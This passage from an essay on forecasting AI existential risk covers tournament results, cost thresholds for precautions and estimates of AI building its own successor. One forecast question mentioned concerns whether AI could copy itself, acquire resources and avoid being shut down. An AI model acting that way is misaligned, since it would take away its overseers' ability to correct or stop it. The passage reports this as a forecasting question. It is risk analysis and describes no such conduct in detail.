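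Yudkowsky denies that concern about AI is Pascal's mugging, because he thinks disaster is likely. The objection fails against anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and counts only people now alive, because the measure above is then worth its cost without any astronomical numbers. The objection is stronger against a single donor or official who claims that a contribution with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else they could do.

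### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People disagree about whether these probabilities are tiny, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried to settle the question by having forecasters argue about it. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over months or a few years. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The table gives median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The AI figures in the middle column come from AI specialists.

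| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion barely changed the views of either the superforecasters or the experts, possibly because both had already considered the main arguments. The two groups also started from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters usually look first at how often similar events have happened, and humans have never gone extinct, whereas experts look first at how a disaster might happen. Self-selection matters too, because people who think extinction is likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it.

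The institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people, who spent about eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed about AI. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The best question they found was whether testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even the answer to that would close only a small part of the gap. The sceptics mostly expected slower change, and many thought AI could do great harm over the next thousand years.

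People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do. If the measure that costs 0.02 units does halve the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.04 per cent. Both the AI specialists' estimate of 3 per cent and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent are above that threshold. If the measure cost 0.5 units, it would be worthwhile only above 1 per cent, and the two groups would disagree about it. Reporting rules are closer to the low-cost measure and a long pause is closer to the high-cost one, so the groups could agree on reporting even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

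### Whether "low-probability" still fits

In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement (full RSI) at about 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. RSI is often called a low-probability, high-impact scenario, but these estimates are too high to count as low-probability.

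Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for its own version of general AI. These forecasts concern a different event from Clark's. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could design its successor long before it could do the work of lawyers and architects.

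Even the slow forecast gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by then is about 40 per cent. Combining medians is crude, but it suggests that the forecasters disagree more about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will. For a government, an event with a 40 per cent chance within 24 years is far more likely than an asteroid strike and calls for a different kind of planning.

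Neither side's record settles the matter. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its current median expert is again substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks have clear answers, which research often lacks, and people who expected a fast takeoff, including the *AI 2027* team, have made mistakes too. Clark knows more than outsiders about what Anthropic's models can do, but he also works at a company whose value rises if people believe him.

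Clark puts the chance of full RSI by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Its arrival by then would be stronger evidence about his forecast than its absence. An observer might start by giving equal credence to Clark's forecast and to a sceptic's 5 per cent. If full RSI arrives by the end of 2028, the observer should be 92 per cent confident that Clark had the better forecast. If it doesn't, confidence in Clark should fall only to about 30 per cent, because he allowed a 40 per cent chance of that result. Reaching the end of 2028 without full RSI would therefore be a poor reason to stop preparing.

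The catastrophe that people fear from full RSI may still count as "low-probability", because it requires further steps. Someone who accepts Clark's 60 per cent might give a 30 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would follow and a 10 per cent chance that it would end in disaster, which puts the chance of disaster by that route at 1.8 per cent. A sceptic who puts the three steps at 10, 10 and 3 per cent gets 0.03 per cent. The first figure is 45 times the threshold at which the cheap measure is worth taking, and the second is just below it. Most of the difference between them comes from the two later steps, which Clark's estimate does not cover.
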